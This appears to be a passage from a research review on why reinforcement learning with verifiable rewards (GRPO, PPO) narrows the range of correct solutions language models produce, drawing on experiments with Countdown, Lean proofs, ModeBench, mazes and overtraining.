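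To locate the loss, Zhou and Li had a solver write out valid solutions and measured how much less likely each token became between an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, the average log-probability fell by 4.50 for tokens before the first arithmetic operation and by 0.28 for later tokens, a 16-fold difference. This means the typical early token became about 90 times less likely, and the typical later token about 1.3 times. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71, an 11-fold difference. Because the solver wrote these solutions, some of the early shift may reflect a change in how the model phrases its openings. But in the PPO run the largest drop was at the first number, which helps determine the family of solutions.

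A second experiment tested whether the model could still complete solutions it no longer started. Zhou and Li gave the late PPO model a short opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let it continue. It reached a valid solution in the chosen family 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. The step-50 model reached one 11.3% of the time with the same kind of opening, so training had made the model better at finishing these solutions even though it had stopped starting them. The model had also used 28 families at step 50 that never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. When given their openings, the late model completed them 52.9% of the time, about as often as the early model.

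Countdown solutions have only six to ten tokens of calculation after the opening. On ordinary mathematics problems, Zhou and Li used the first calculation in a trace as a stand-in for the opening. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with SimpleRL, a public series of models trained from them by RLVR. After training, the entropy of the first calculation was 30% lower at 7B and 41% lower at 14B, while pass@64 hardly changed. In one word problem about baking cookies, 10 of the base model's 59 correct solutions worked backwards from the final number. None of the trained 7B model's 64 solutions did, and 53 of them set up the same kind of equation. When given first calculations that only the base model had produced, the trained model still reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on grade-school problems and 71.3% on MATH500.

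OLMo-3 7B, which went through supervised and preference training before RLVR, kept most of its variety, so the narrowing is not inevitable. The entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 during the RLVR stage, while accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.3%. The two model families differ in their data and in much else, so the comparison does not show which difference preserved the variety in OLMo's first calculations.

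Meng and colleagues took traces that RLVR-trained models wrote on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at every position. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probabilities hardly changed at more than 98% of positions after SimpleRL training and at more than 83% after DAPO training. The average change was largest near the start of the response, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end.

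These few changes account for most of the improvement. When Meng and colleagues let the base model write but replaced fewer than 4% of its tokens with choices from the SimpleRL model, accuracy rose from about 8% to the trained model's 25%. Training can therefore make a solution dominant by changing only a few decisions. The method examines only paths the trained model still takes, so it cannot show how probabilities changed along abandoned solutions, which the Countdown experiment measured.

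Frequency-dependent credit may help explain why the beginning of a response changes most. At the first token, all rollouts for a prompt share one context, so their credit adds up directly. Once the rollouts differ by a few words, their credit can add up only through the shared parameters. Neither study tested this explanation. In a related result, Park and colleagues found that GRPO's token choices were much closer to certain than those of their modified method in the first two thirds of a response, and about equally certain in the last third.

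### An invented vocabulary

During pretraining, a language model learns how often ordinary words occur. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models 64 new tokens with no prior meaning and trained them to reason with short sequences of these tokens before answering. Researchers can therefore watch the tokens' frequency distribution develop almost from nothing.

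The token distribution was even at first. In a warm-up phase, the researchers assigned tokens at random and then trained the model on sequences it had generated. By the end of this phase, the model used a few tokens more than the rest and some hardly at all. During a million episodes of GRPO, one token then became far more common than the others. The final frequencies resembled a power law, with a few very common tokens and many rarely used ones.

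We would expect this if common tokens received more reinforcement, but the experiment is weak evidence for that cause. The imbalance started before reinforcement learning, and some tokens that were rare after the warm-up became more common during GRPO. The reward came from another language model, not an automatic answer checker. Natural languages have similar frequency distributions, so a skewed vocabulary may simply be useful. The counts also combine all prompts, and a model could use a few tokens very often while still solving each problem in several ways.

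### Many wordings, one method

The entropy of complete traces splits exactly into two parts, which shows why high token entropy can coexist with very few distinct solutions:

$$H(\text{trace})=H(\text{method})+H(\text{wording}\mid\text{method})$$

Suppose every trace has 500 tokens and the average entropy per token is 0.200, which gives a total of 100. If the model chooses evenly among three methods, that choice accounts for only $\log 3\approx1.1$ of the total. If two of the methods disappear while the wording stays equally varied, the average entropy falls from 0.200 to 0.198, which would be too small a change to distinguish from noise on a training graph.

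Average entropy can also appear to have collapsed when a model still uses several methods. A model that divides its attempts evenly among three methods, but words each method the same way every time, has an average entropy of 0.002.

In the PPO run on Countdown, the entropy of the next operator fell by 28%, from 0.574 to 0.415, while solution coverage fell by 67%. Zhou and Li measured this entropy just before operators in text the model had written, after it had chosen a number and perhaps completed several earlier steps. A model can still spread probability over several operators at these points but never reach the points where different solutions begin. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR strongly compresses the symbolic parts of traces, especially the logical tokens that carry the structure of the argument. An average over all tokens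 gives these logical tokens the same weight as the words around them.

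## What happens to common and rare solutions in trained language models?

After GRPO, language models usually produce fewer kinds of correct solution, and most of those that remain are ones the base model already favoured. Both findings have exceptions. The evidence that solutions remain because they were common is much weaker than the evidence that the range of solutions narrows.

### Ranking proofs in Lean

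The most direct comparison of common and rare solutions comes from formal theorem proving. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a program checks every step, so a flawed proof cannot earn a reward by luck. *Rewarding the Unlikely*, by He, Fried and Welleck, describes training DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that could already write some Lean proofs, on 9,600 statements. Training used each statement once, and the model made 32 attempts at it.

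The researchers then ranked the 32 attempts on each of the first 800 statements by their probability under the initial model, and checked whether each correct proof had become more likely by the end of training. Correct proofs near the top of the ranking often had, while those at the bottom almost never had. He, Fried and Welleck call this pattern rank bias. They recorded only whether a proof had become more likely, not by how much, because the size of the change varied too widely, with extreme outliers.

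On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly improved pass@N for N from 1 to 16, but at the largest values of N, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the initial one. Rank bias could explain this, because pass@N depends mainly on solutions with a probability of around $1/N$. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more likely. If the model initially proves a theorem half the time, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60% and pass@512 stays at 100%. If it initially proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Training that makes only common proofs more likely does not produce this gain in pass@512.

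The ranking has two weaknesses as evidence about frequency. First, it uses the probability of the whole proof, which falls with every added token, so a general shift towards shorter proofs would also look like rank bias. Second, the 800 statements came from the first twelfth of the run, so the final probabilities of their proofs depend heavily on later training on other theorems, as well as on the credit those proofs received.

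The third and more basic weakness is that anything that sharpens a distribution produces rank bias, whether or not rewards are involved. If three proofs have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, raising each number to the power 1.5 and rescaling gives 58%, 27% and 15%. The most common proof becomes more likely and the other two become less likely. Rank bias therefore describes sharpening well but doesn't identify its cause.

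### Is the optimiser to blame?

He, Fried and Welleck attribute rank bias to "the optimizer's biases" rather than the loss function, though they do not say which property of the optimiser is responsible. GRPO's objective gives the same reward for making a correct proof 20% more likely, whether the proof is common or rare, and a rare proof needs a much smaller increase in probability to get there. Rare proofs should therefore be the easiest to improve, but GRPO neglected them.

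Cao and colleagues instead blame how credit accumulates, since a solution form receives an advantage each time it appears in a group. The two explanations are largely compatible. In the logit model, a gradient step through the softmax favours common solutions even though the objective does not. In a finite group, this bias appears as repeated credit for the solutions that are sampled more often. The bias that He, Fried and Welleck found may therefore come from ordinary gradient ascent on logits rather than from a particular optimiser or setting.

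Their toy experiment fits this reading. A small two-layer network chose one of 128 actions, and every action that scored above a threshold earned the same reward. GRPO showed rank bias here too. These actions have no length or wording, and one action can appear several times in a group, so the bias does not depend on anything specific to text. The experiment also shows how narrowing can do harm later. As training went on, pass@32 improved at the threshold used in training but got worse at much higher thresholds, presumably because training neglected some of the actions that could pass them.

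The two accounts suggest different interventions. Sharing credit evenly between solution forms should help if repetition is the problem, and changing the update steps should help if the problem is how far each step moves the policy. He, Fried and Welleck tried changing the steps by making two or three passes over each batch. The first pass can push common proofs to the clipping limit, so later passes act mainly on rarer ones. With 32 attempts per statement, these runs solved about 8,000 of the 9,600 training statements, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model.

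Extra passes made rare proofs more likely but did not remove the bias, so they do not settle the question. The runs with extra passes also used a KL penalty five times as strong. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped pass@N from deteriorating at large N but did not make the lowest-ranked proofs more likely. The proofs were short, nearly always under 512 tokens, and He, Fried and Welleck caution that models that write long chains of reasoning may behave differently.

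### Correct answers that the base model favoured

Park and colleagues took correct answers written by the trained model and calculated how likely the base model would have been to write them, rather than following old solutions through training. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, GRPO moved the correct answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards text that was already probable under the base model.

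This agrees with the Lean result and has a similar weakness, because lowering the base model's sampling temperature would shift its answers in the same direction. The comparison also appears to pool the answers to all 30 problems, so if GRPO makes some problems contribute more correct answers, the curve can move even if the solutions to each problem stay the same.

Other measurements show how much these models narrowed. In the 1.5B model, average token entropy fell from 0.605 to 0.157 during the first 100 training steps and to 0.041 by step 580. The 7B model's fall in distinct openings to 0.66, mentioned earlier, occurred over the same number of steps. On one geometry problem from the training set, all eight GRPO rollouts applied Apollonius's theorem with only small differences in wording. A model trained with the researchers' modified method also found a proof using coordinates. This single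 chosen example does not show how the base model would have divided its attempts.

### Why did coverage rise in Qwen and fall in Llama?

Park and colleagues trained three models on the same mathematics dataset with groups of eight. The table shows pass@64 before and after ordinary GRPO.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 32.0 → 36.2 | 34.7 → 39.9 | 21.5 → 6.7 |
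| AIME 2024 | 39.1 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 59.4 | 36.5 → 36.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.3 → 91.3 | 89.8 → 87.9 | 90.8 → 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 64.0 → 63.1 | 67.7 → 65.0 | 60.1 → 44.4 |
| MATH-500 | 92.9 → 92.0 | 94.1 → 92.8 | 89.5 → 77.3 |
| Average | 63.5 → 65.8 | 68.4 → 69.0 | 59.7 → 46.2 |

All three runs used the same rule for assigning credit, so frequency-dependent reinforcement alone cannot determine whether coverage rises or falls. The model, the problems or other details of training must also matter.

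The 7B model shows why pass@64 is a poor measure of the effect. Its openings became much less varied, but its average pass@64 rose slightly. Pass@64 does not measure how a model divides its correct answers between solutions. Gains on some problems can also outweigh losses on others in the average. This model's pass@64 rose on the two AIME sets and fell on the other three benchmarks.

Qwen's higher score and Llama's lower score therefore do not show whether rare solutions survived in Qwen or whether common solutions displaced them in Llama. Llama may have lost skills for some other reason, though probably not longer training, because it was trained for only 8 passes through the data and the Qwen models for 20. But the models also differ in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, so we cannot tell from this comparison what made Llama more vulnerable.

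GRPO lowered pass@64 on two programming benchmarks, with little or no gain in pass@1. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, pass@1 rose only from 61.3% for the base model to 61.9%, while pass@64 fell from 88.4% to 74.1%. On LiveCodeBench, pass@1 fell from 13.2% to 11.2% and pass@64 from 30.0% to 15.5%.

### How often models use each reasoning step

A model can also lose diversity by relying on the same few steps in many different solutions. To measure this, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) built graphs of reasoning steps in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They sampled 256 responses to each problem in three competition benchmarks, split the responses into sentences, and grouped sentences with similar meanings into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster became a node, and each response became a path between nodes.

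They then ranked the nodes by how often a model visited them. The frequencies fell roughly exponentially, following

$$\log_{10}X(R)=\alpha-\beta R$$

where $X(R)$ is the frequency of the node at rank $R$, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how steeply frequency falls. Reinforcement learning made $\beta$ about 2.5 times as large. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, reduced it to about a third. To see what this means, suppose it takes 500 ranks for frequency to fall tenfold in a base model. It would then take about 200 ranks after reinforcement learning and 1,500 after supervised fine-tuning.

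These changes went in the same direction when the researchers used 1,000 or 3,000 clusters, a different distance measure, or another way of representing sentences. Base models and their reinforcement-trained versions also visited largely similar sets of nodes. In these models, reinforcement learning mostly changed how often existing steps appeared.

However, the graphs combine correct and incorrect responses, so a model that stopped making many rare mistakes would have a steeper curve even if it kept all of its correct methods. Matsutani and colleagues' comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also limited because it used public models and did not control for differences in training data. Most of the fine-tuned models had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and wrote much longer responses, and longer responses alone could spread visits over more nodes.

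Another analysis clustered whole responses by shared sequences of characters and counted correct and incorrect clusters separately. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of incorrect clusters. It also reduced the number of correct clusters in the main comparisons, which used Qwen models from 1.5B to 14B, but that number grew in Llama-3.1-8B.

The drop in correct clusters is more informative than the drop in incorrect ones. As a model becomes more accurate, fewer of its 256 responses per problem are wrong, so the number of incorrect clusters is almost certain to fall. More of its responses are correct, and these would normally form more clusters. The drop in correct clusters therefore suggests that the model's correct solutions became less varied, at least in wording. Llama's increase in correct clusters may only reflect its higher accuracy.

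### Programs that can tell solutions apart

More recent experiments use tasks in which a program can identify each solution, rather than judging similarity from wording. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench from five such tasks. In one, the model colours a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. In another, it chooses ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits. The program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it represents.

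Their diversity measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. The name stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. A model that divides its correct answers 75–25 between two solutions scores 0.375, and one that always gives the same solution scores 0. Unlike pass@k, the score does not rise merely because a model becomes more accurate.

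d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a related method that gives more weight to successes when they are rare. Diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The clearest example was a task that asks for a short Python function. The untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, but after Dr. GRPO this number fell to as few as 22. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost nearly all of its diversity, about 99% on average across the tasks where the researchers could measure it.

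This is strong evidence of narrowing because it doesn't depend on wording, and the researchers repeated the runs with five random seeds. However, the tasks are small and artificial, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Each update also used only one problem, so chance had more influence than in typical training, where an update averages over dozens or hundreds of problems.

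The benchmark also suggests that large commercial models have strong preferences. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, answered 99.1% of the questions on the first three difficulty levels correctly, but their average PCMD was only 0.23. GPT-5.6 Sol solved each of 128 harder graph problems correctly in all eight attempts, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem had identical colourings. The results include no comparison with these models before reinforcement learning, so their preferences may come from pretraining or another stage of training.

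Narrowing also occurs in the range of solutions a model finds to problems it can still solve. In the PPO run on Countdown described earlier, Zhou and Li found that 64% of the problems solved at step 50 were still solvable at step 275, but only 31% of the individual solutions found at step 50 ever appeared again.

### When a rare solution wins

In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) found cases where the base model's most common solution to a problem did not become more dominant with training, although it usually should if only frequency mattered. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to turn questions into database queries, and counted two correct queries as different strategies if their structures differed, for example if one joined two tables and the other used a nested query.

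GRPO and three alternative methods roughly doubled single-attempt accuracy, from 25% to between 52% and 56%. But on questions that the base model had solved in at least two ways, the trained models produced only 34–39% of the base model's correct strategies in 128 attempts. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because a second set of 128 attempts from the base model would also miss some of its rarer strategies. On some questions, the trained models settled on a strategy that the base model had rarely used.

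Such reversals contradict the simplest version of the frequency account, in which training on one problem doesn't affect the others. But frequency across the whole dataset may still matter. A strategy that is rare on one question may be common on many others, and training on those questions can make it more likely everywhere. A rare strategy may also overtake a common one because it works more reliably, or by chance.

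*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a controlled setting in which every step a model takes can be classified as valid or spurious. Models trained with GRPO found many more valid shortcuts than those trained with RFT, a method based on supervised fine-tuning, especially later in training. RFT also produced plenty of new kinds of step, but many more of them were spurious. The paper's explanation is that GRPO favours reliable steps because it strengthens whatever is more common in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same problem.

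This matches the earlier result that a strategy gains credit only if it succeeds more often than its group as a whole. A rare strategy can therefore overtake a common one that succeeds less often. Under the frequency account, the common strategy's lead should grow only when the two are about equally successful.

### Which experiments isolate frequency as the cause?

A controlled test would compare two solution forms that succeed equally often and vary only how common each one is before training. If the form that starts out more common usually dominates after training, frequency is the cause. Lochab and colleagues came close to this in a simulation that varied the initial split between correct outputs. None of the language-model experiments described here does the same.

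The Lean rankings and the shift towards the base model's favoured answers show that initial probability correlates with later success. However, a solution may be common because it is short, easy to carry out or useful on many problems, and any of these could help it survive even if frequency had no effect. ModeBench's before-and-after comparison shows that correct solutions became less varied, but not that the most common ones survived because they were common. The step graphs don't separate correct from incorrect reasoning. *DyJR* (2026) found fewer strategies after GRPO on 50 mathematics problems, but its counts also included coherent attempts with wrong answers.

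A drop in pass@k is even weaker evidence, because it also occurred in the mazes of Plyusov and colleagues, which each had only one correct route.

Experiments that change the training rule come closer to a causal test. When Park and colleagues reduced the weight of rollouts with a high average token probability, average pass@64 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 65.8 to 68.1, as we would expect if common solutions were receiving too much credit. But average token probability is a rough substitute for frequency, and the change also affected incorrect rollouts. With groups of eight and an average token probability of 0.95, the change multiplies a rollout's contribution by about 0.13, which makes the KL penalty almost eight times as strong by comparison. Pass@k also rose in Cao and colleagues' random-cluster control, where the clusters were meaningless, so the gain may not come from correcting the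 credit given to common solutions.

An experiment by d'Aliberti and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on a language model. Alongside ordinary training, they stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and kept training on the stored examples. They compared two versions that differed only in how these examples were weighted. One gave every solution equal weight, and the other weighted each solution in proportion to how often it had appeared in new correct rollouts. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B found an average of 0.32 more additional solutions per problem in eight attempts than with proportional weights (95% interval 0.27 to 0.36). There was no clear difference in pass@8. Equal weights also led to more additional solutions in several comparisons using larger models.

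This shows that weighting solutions by frequency can reduce diversity compared with weighting them equally. It doesn't show how much of GRPO's own narrowing comes from frequency, because the researchers changed the weights on stored examples, not GRPO's credit rule. Equal weighting also pushes the model towards an even split, in addition to removing the advantage of common solutions. If a model divides its correct answers 75–25, training on stored examples with those same weights can preserve that split, whereas training with equal weights pulls it towards 50–50. At least part of the difference in diversity may therefore come from equal weighting making the split more even, rather than from frequency weighting making it less even.

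## Can training on easy problems narrow reasoning on others?

Training on some problems can lower a model's chance of solving others, even when each problem has only one correct solution. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so reinforcing a solution to one also changes its answers to the others. Pass@k can therefore fall even if common correct solutions don't displace rare ones.

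### Mazes with one correct route

Plyusov and colleagues removed competition between correct solutions by training a small transformer, with about 3 million parameters, to solve mazes in which only the shortest route counted as correct. They first trained it for 1,500 steps to imitate correct routes through 17 × 17 mazes. They then trained it with GRPO for 20,000 steps, using 256 mazes per step from a pool of one million, and tested it on 256 other mazes.

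Pass@k on the test mazes often fell early in GRPO training and later recovered. The missed-solution formula cannot explain the fall, because each maze has only one correct route and a group must contain that route to produce an update, so the chance of a miss is zero. Giving less weight to mazes the model often solved made the fall smaller, which suggests that easy mazes contributed to it.

| Group size | Final pass@1 | Final pass@256 |
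|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| 16 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| 32 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| 64 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| 128 | 75.8 | 76.9 |

By the end, 255 extra attempts raised the share of mazes solved by less than two percentage points. With groups of eight, the model solved about 72% of the mazes almost every time and about 27% almost never. Unlike the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the table shows no dip at groups of eight. We would expect this if missed alternatives contributed to the Qwen dip, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

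The early fall was temporary, and there is no score from before GRPO to compare these final scores with, so the experiment does not establish a lasting loss. The model was also tiny and had never been trained on ordinary text. Still, the mazes show that pass@k can fall without competition between correct solutions.

### How an update on one problem reaches another

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, approximate how one update on a response $y$ to problem $x$ changes the probability of a response $y'$ to another problem $x'$:

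$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The product of the two gradients is the alignment $K$ from the earlier approximation, now between traces for different problems. If $K$ is negative and $y'$ is correct, learning to solve $x$ makes the model worse at solving $x'$. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

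Suppose a model uses algebra on half of geometry problems and draws a diagram on the other half. It cannot yet adapt this choice to the problem. On an easy problem, algebra succeeds 90% of the time and a diagram 50%. On a hard problem, algebra never works and a diagram succeeds 10% of the time. The table shows what happens as training makes algebra more common.

| Use of algebra | Success on easy problem | Success on hard problem | Average pass@1 | Pass@64 on hard problem |
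|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 96% |
| 80% | 82% | 2% | 42% | 73% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 6% |

Average reward rises throughout, so there is no apparent reason to stop training, yet the chance of solving the hard problem within 64 attempts falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A model could avoid this loss by learning to use algebra only on the easy problem.

Something similar seems to have happened to Qwen2.5-Math, which can reason in ordinary language or by writing code. Nguyen and colleagues found that reasoning in language was initially more accurate on their training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science questions. During training, the model increasingly used language on Minerva too. The 1.5B version's pass@1 on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. Reasoning in language could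 have spread because it worked better on the training problems, whether or not it was more common there.

To look for interference more generally, Nguyen and colleagues saved four of the base model's responses to each training problem and measured how updates on other problems changed the probabilities of those responses. These changes grew during training, and correct responses increasingly lost probability. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. When the likelihood of correct test solutions dropped more between two checkpoints, pass@128 tended to drop more too.

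This correlation does not prove that interference caused the drop. A saved solution also becomes less likely when the model rewords it or replaces it with another correct method, even though neither change makes the problem harder to solve. The experiment does show that clipping does little to protect problems outside the batch. The share of probability ratios outside the clipping range stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on the saved responses.

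Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that the loss of diversity on solved problems carried over to unsolved ones. GRPO does not directly update the model on a problem it never solves, so any narrowing of its answers to that problem must come mainly from training on other problems. However, a smaller range of final answers may partly reflect fewer careless errors, so it does not prove that the model has lost useful methods.

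### Frequency dependence between problems

Interference between problems becomes frequency-dependent when the problems a model already solves more often also have more influence on its shared parameters. Under GRPO, a group's update scales with the standard deviation of its rewards, $\sigma$. In groups of eight, $\sigma$ averages about 0.46 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.026 for one it solves 1% of the time. If the two problems favour opposite changes, the first has about 18 times as much weight, other things being equal.

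But $\sigma$ is also 0.026 for a problem the model solves 99% of the time. GRPO gives the most weight to problems that the model partly solves, and nearly mastered problems can dominate only if there are many of them. This qualifies the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that highly solvable problems dominate training. As evidence, they report that accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark tended to rise on problems the base model was already likely to solve correctly and fall on those it was unlikely to solve.

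Progress on an easy problem can make a hard one more solvable, for example when both need the same algebra. This also differs from competition within a problem, where one correct solution taking a larger share of the within-correct distribution necessarily leaves a smaller share for the others. So although frequency across problems affects how strongly each problem influences the model, whether that influence helps or harms the others depends on how their gradients align.

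### Similar prompts

Fan and colleagues study this influence between similar prompts, such as two problems that rely on the same theorem. They show that, with unlimited samples, the best policy under a KL penalty does not make any correct solution less likely. That result treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover a model whose shared parameters force a compromise between prompts.

For a finite group, they derive the policy that the sampled rewards would favour:

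$$\hat\pi(o_i)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_i\,A_i}{\beta\,G}\right)$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of times response $o_i$ appears in the group. The probabilities of all unsampled responses, correct or wrong, change by the same factor. They fall whenever every sampled correct response was initially more likely than every sampled wrong one.

Fan and colleagues attribute the contrast between their two results to limited sampling, but this cannot fully explain it. As the group grows, $N_i/G$ approaches the response's probability under the current policy, so the formula still favours common correct solutions and does not converge to the result for unlimited samples.

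They then argue that this imbalance carries over to similar prompts, since an update raises the probability of the sampled correct responses more than that of other correct ones. The proof assumes that each response's gradient aligns more closely with itself than with those of other responses, and that alignment weakens by a constant factor between prompts. They tested the idea on a small classifier with labels such as "Cat", "Persian" and "Siamese", not on a language model. They trained it only on the Persian input and rewarded the labels "Cat" and "Persian". Afterwards, the classifier was less likely to label a Siamese input "Siamese", especially when the two inputs were similar and the groups were large.

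The test shows that training on one input can worsen answers to another. But "Siamese" counted as a wrong answer during training, not as a correct answer displaced by a more common one. The classifier may have carried over to other inputs a penalty that was appropriate for Persian inputs.

### Training on after the model has learned

Narrowing can also come from continuing to train after accuracy on new problems has stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. After the fifth pass, accuracy on new problems levelled off at about 72%, while success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

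The base model's average pass@256 on those benchmarks was 79.7%, so about half of the total drop came during the first five passes, when accuracy was still improving. Late training therefore cannot be the only cause.

Chen and colleagues also use "overtraining" in a broader sense, for updates on problems where the measure of interest has little room to improve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already $1-(7/8)^{256}$, or practically 1. By this standard, most RLVR updates are overtraining with respect to pass@256. This lack of room explains why those updates can't raise pass@256 much. To explain why they lower it, Chen and colleagues rely on the same frequency-dependent reinforcement as other accounts, so "overtraining" partly describes when that reinforcement does harm.

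They came closer to isolating the harmful updates by grouping training problems by success rate. Training only on problems where all eight rollouts failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. However, the groups differ in the kind of feedback as well as in difficulty, since training can only penalise rollouts when all eight fail and only reinforce them when all eight succeed. The researchers used rewards of +1 and −1 without comparing rollouts within a group. GRPO, which does compare them, would make no update in either case.

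That difference also affects the 20-pass run. Its final pass@256 matches the paper's baseline for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. The share of groups with at least seven correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3% during training. GRPO skips groups in which all eight rollouts are correct, so it may do less damage at this stage.

If overtraining on mastered problems is the main cause of narrowing, it should begin mostly after accuracy levels off, and removing those problems should prevent it. If the main cause is that common reasoning paths are reinforced more often within each problem, narrowing should start earlier and slow down as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

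### Starting from a narrowed model

A model's outputs may already have little variety when reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked programming solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. The table shows averages over three random seeds.

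| Fine-tuning passes | Entropy before GRPO | pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

More fine-tuning made the model slightly more accurate at first but made it a worse starting point for GRPO. In one run that started from the most fine-tuned version, pass@10 on 40 problems fell from 52.7% to 17.6% between steps 50 and 200, then partly recovered to 33.1% by step 400.

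In that collapse, pass@1 also fell, from 8.5% to 2.0%, so the model was becoming less able to solve the problems at all, rather than losing rare correct solutions while a common one took over. At a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct rollout and produce no update. Missing updates could slow recovery, but they do not by themselves make a model worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay, which gradually shrinks a model's parameters, contributed to the decline, but they did not test this separately.

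The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 35–41% of problems before GRPO, and average pass@10 rose slightly after GRPO for all four of its fine-tuned versions. Its entropy had also fallen with more fine-tuning, so lower entropy does not always lead to collapse.

To distinguish narrowing inherited from earlier training from narrowing caused by GRPO, researchers would need to measure how often the model produces each correct solution before GRPO begins. They could then run GRPO on versions of the model that are equally accurate but produce those solutions in different proportions. The two causes can also combine, since fine-tuning may make one solution more common and GRPO then increases its lead by reinforcing common solutions more often.

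### Penalties on nearly correct answers

Penalising a wrong answer can also make a similar correct answer less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the odd prime numbers below 30. A wrong rollout lists the primes correctly but omits 29 from its list of odd numbers, so it answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct steps along with the mistake. The penalties that most limited the probability of the correct rollouts included those on words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

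Deng and colleagues measured the effect by making a single GRPO update on one question, recording how the likelihood of its correct rollouts changed, and then resetting the model for the next question. On some questions, the correct rollouts barely became more likely, or became less likely. When the update did not penalise wrong rollouts, the likelihood gain on many of these questions was several times larger. The researchers' theorem links the effect to how similar the model's internal representations of correct and wrong rollouts are. This fits their finding that the worst cases often involved nearly correct answers.

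Penalties still help overall. Removing them all lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%, and on some questions the correct rollouts gained less likelihood without them. These tests measured accuracy with one answer per problem, not coverage. Chen and colleagues saw pass@256 rise when they trained only on failed groups, which is evidence against penalties being the main cause of lost coverage.

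This mechanism depends on how much a correct solution resembles failed attempts, not on how rare it is. A common method that often goes wrong may therefore lose more probability than a rare method that looks unlike the failures. Training only on correct rollouts would help to separate the explanations, because narrowing should largely disappear if penalties cause it but continue if common solutions receive too much positive credit.

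### An experiment that could separate the causes

The controlled test proposed earlier, with two equally successful methods, A and B, could be extended to separate these causes. Suppose a program can tell the methods apart. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model to the same accuracy, with A making up 80% of correct answers in some copies and 20% in others. After reinforcement learning, they would measure the split between A and B on new problems where both work, and pass@k on problems that only A or only B can solve.

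| Possible cause | Training condition | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency within a problem | Train only on problems that both methods solve | The method that starts ahead gains, whether it is A or B, but not if both receive equal total credit |
| Interference between problems | Train only on single-method problems, with A's easier in some runs and B's in others | The method for the easier problems spreads, and pass@k falls on those that need the other |
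| Overtraining | Drop each problem once seven of eight rollouts are correct | Most of the narrowing disappears |
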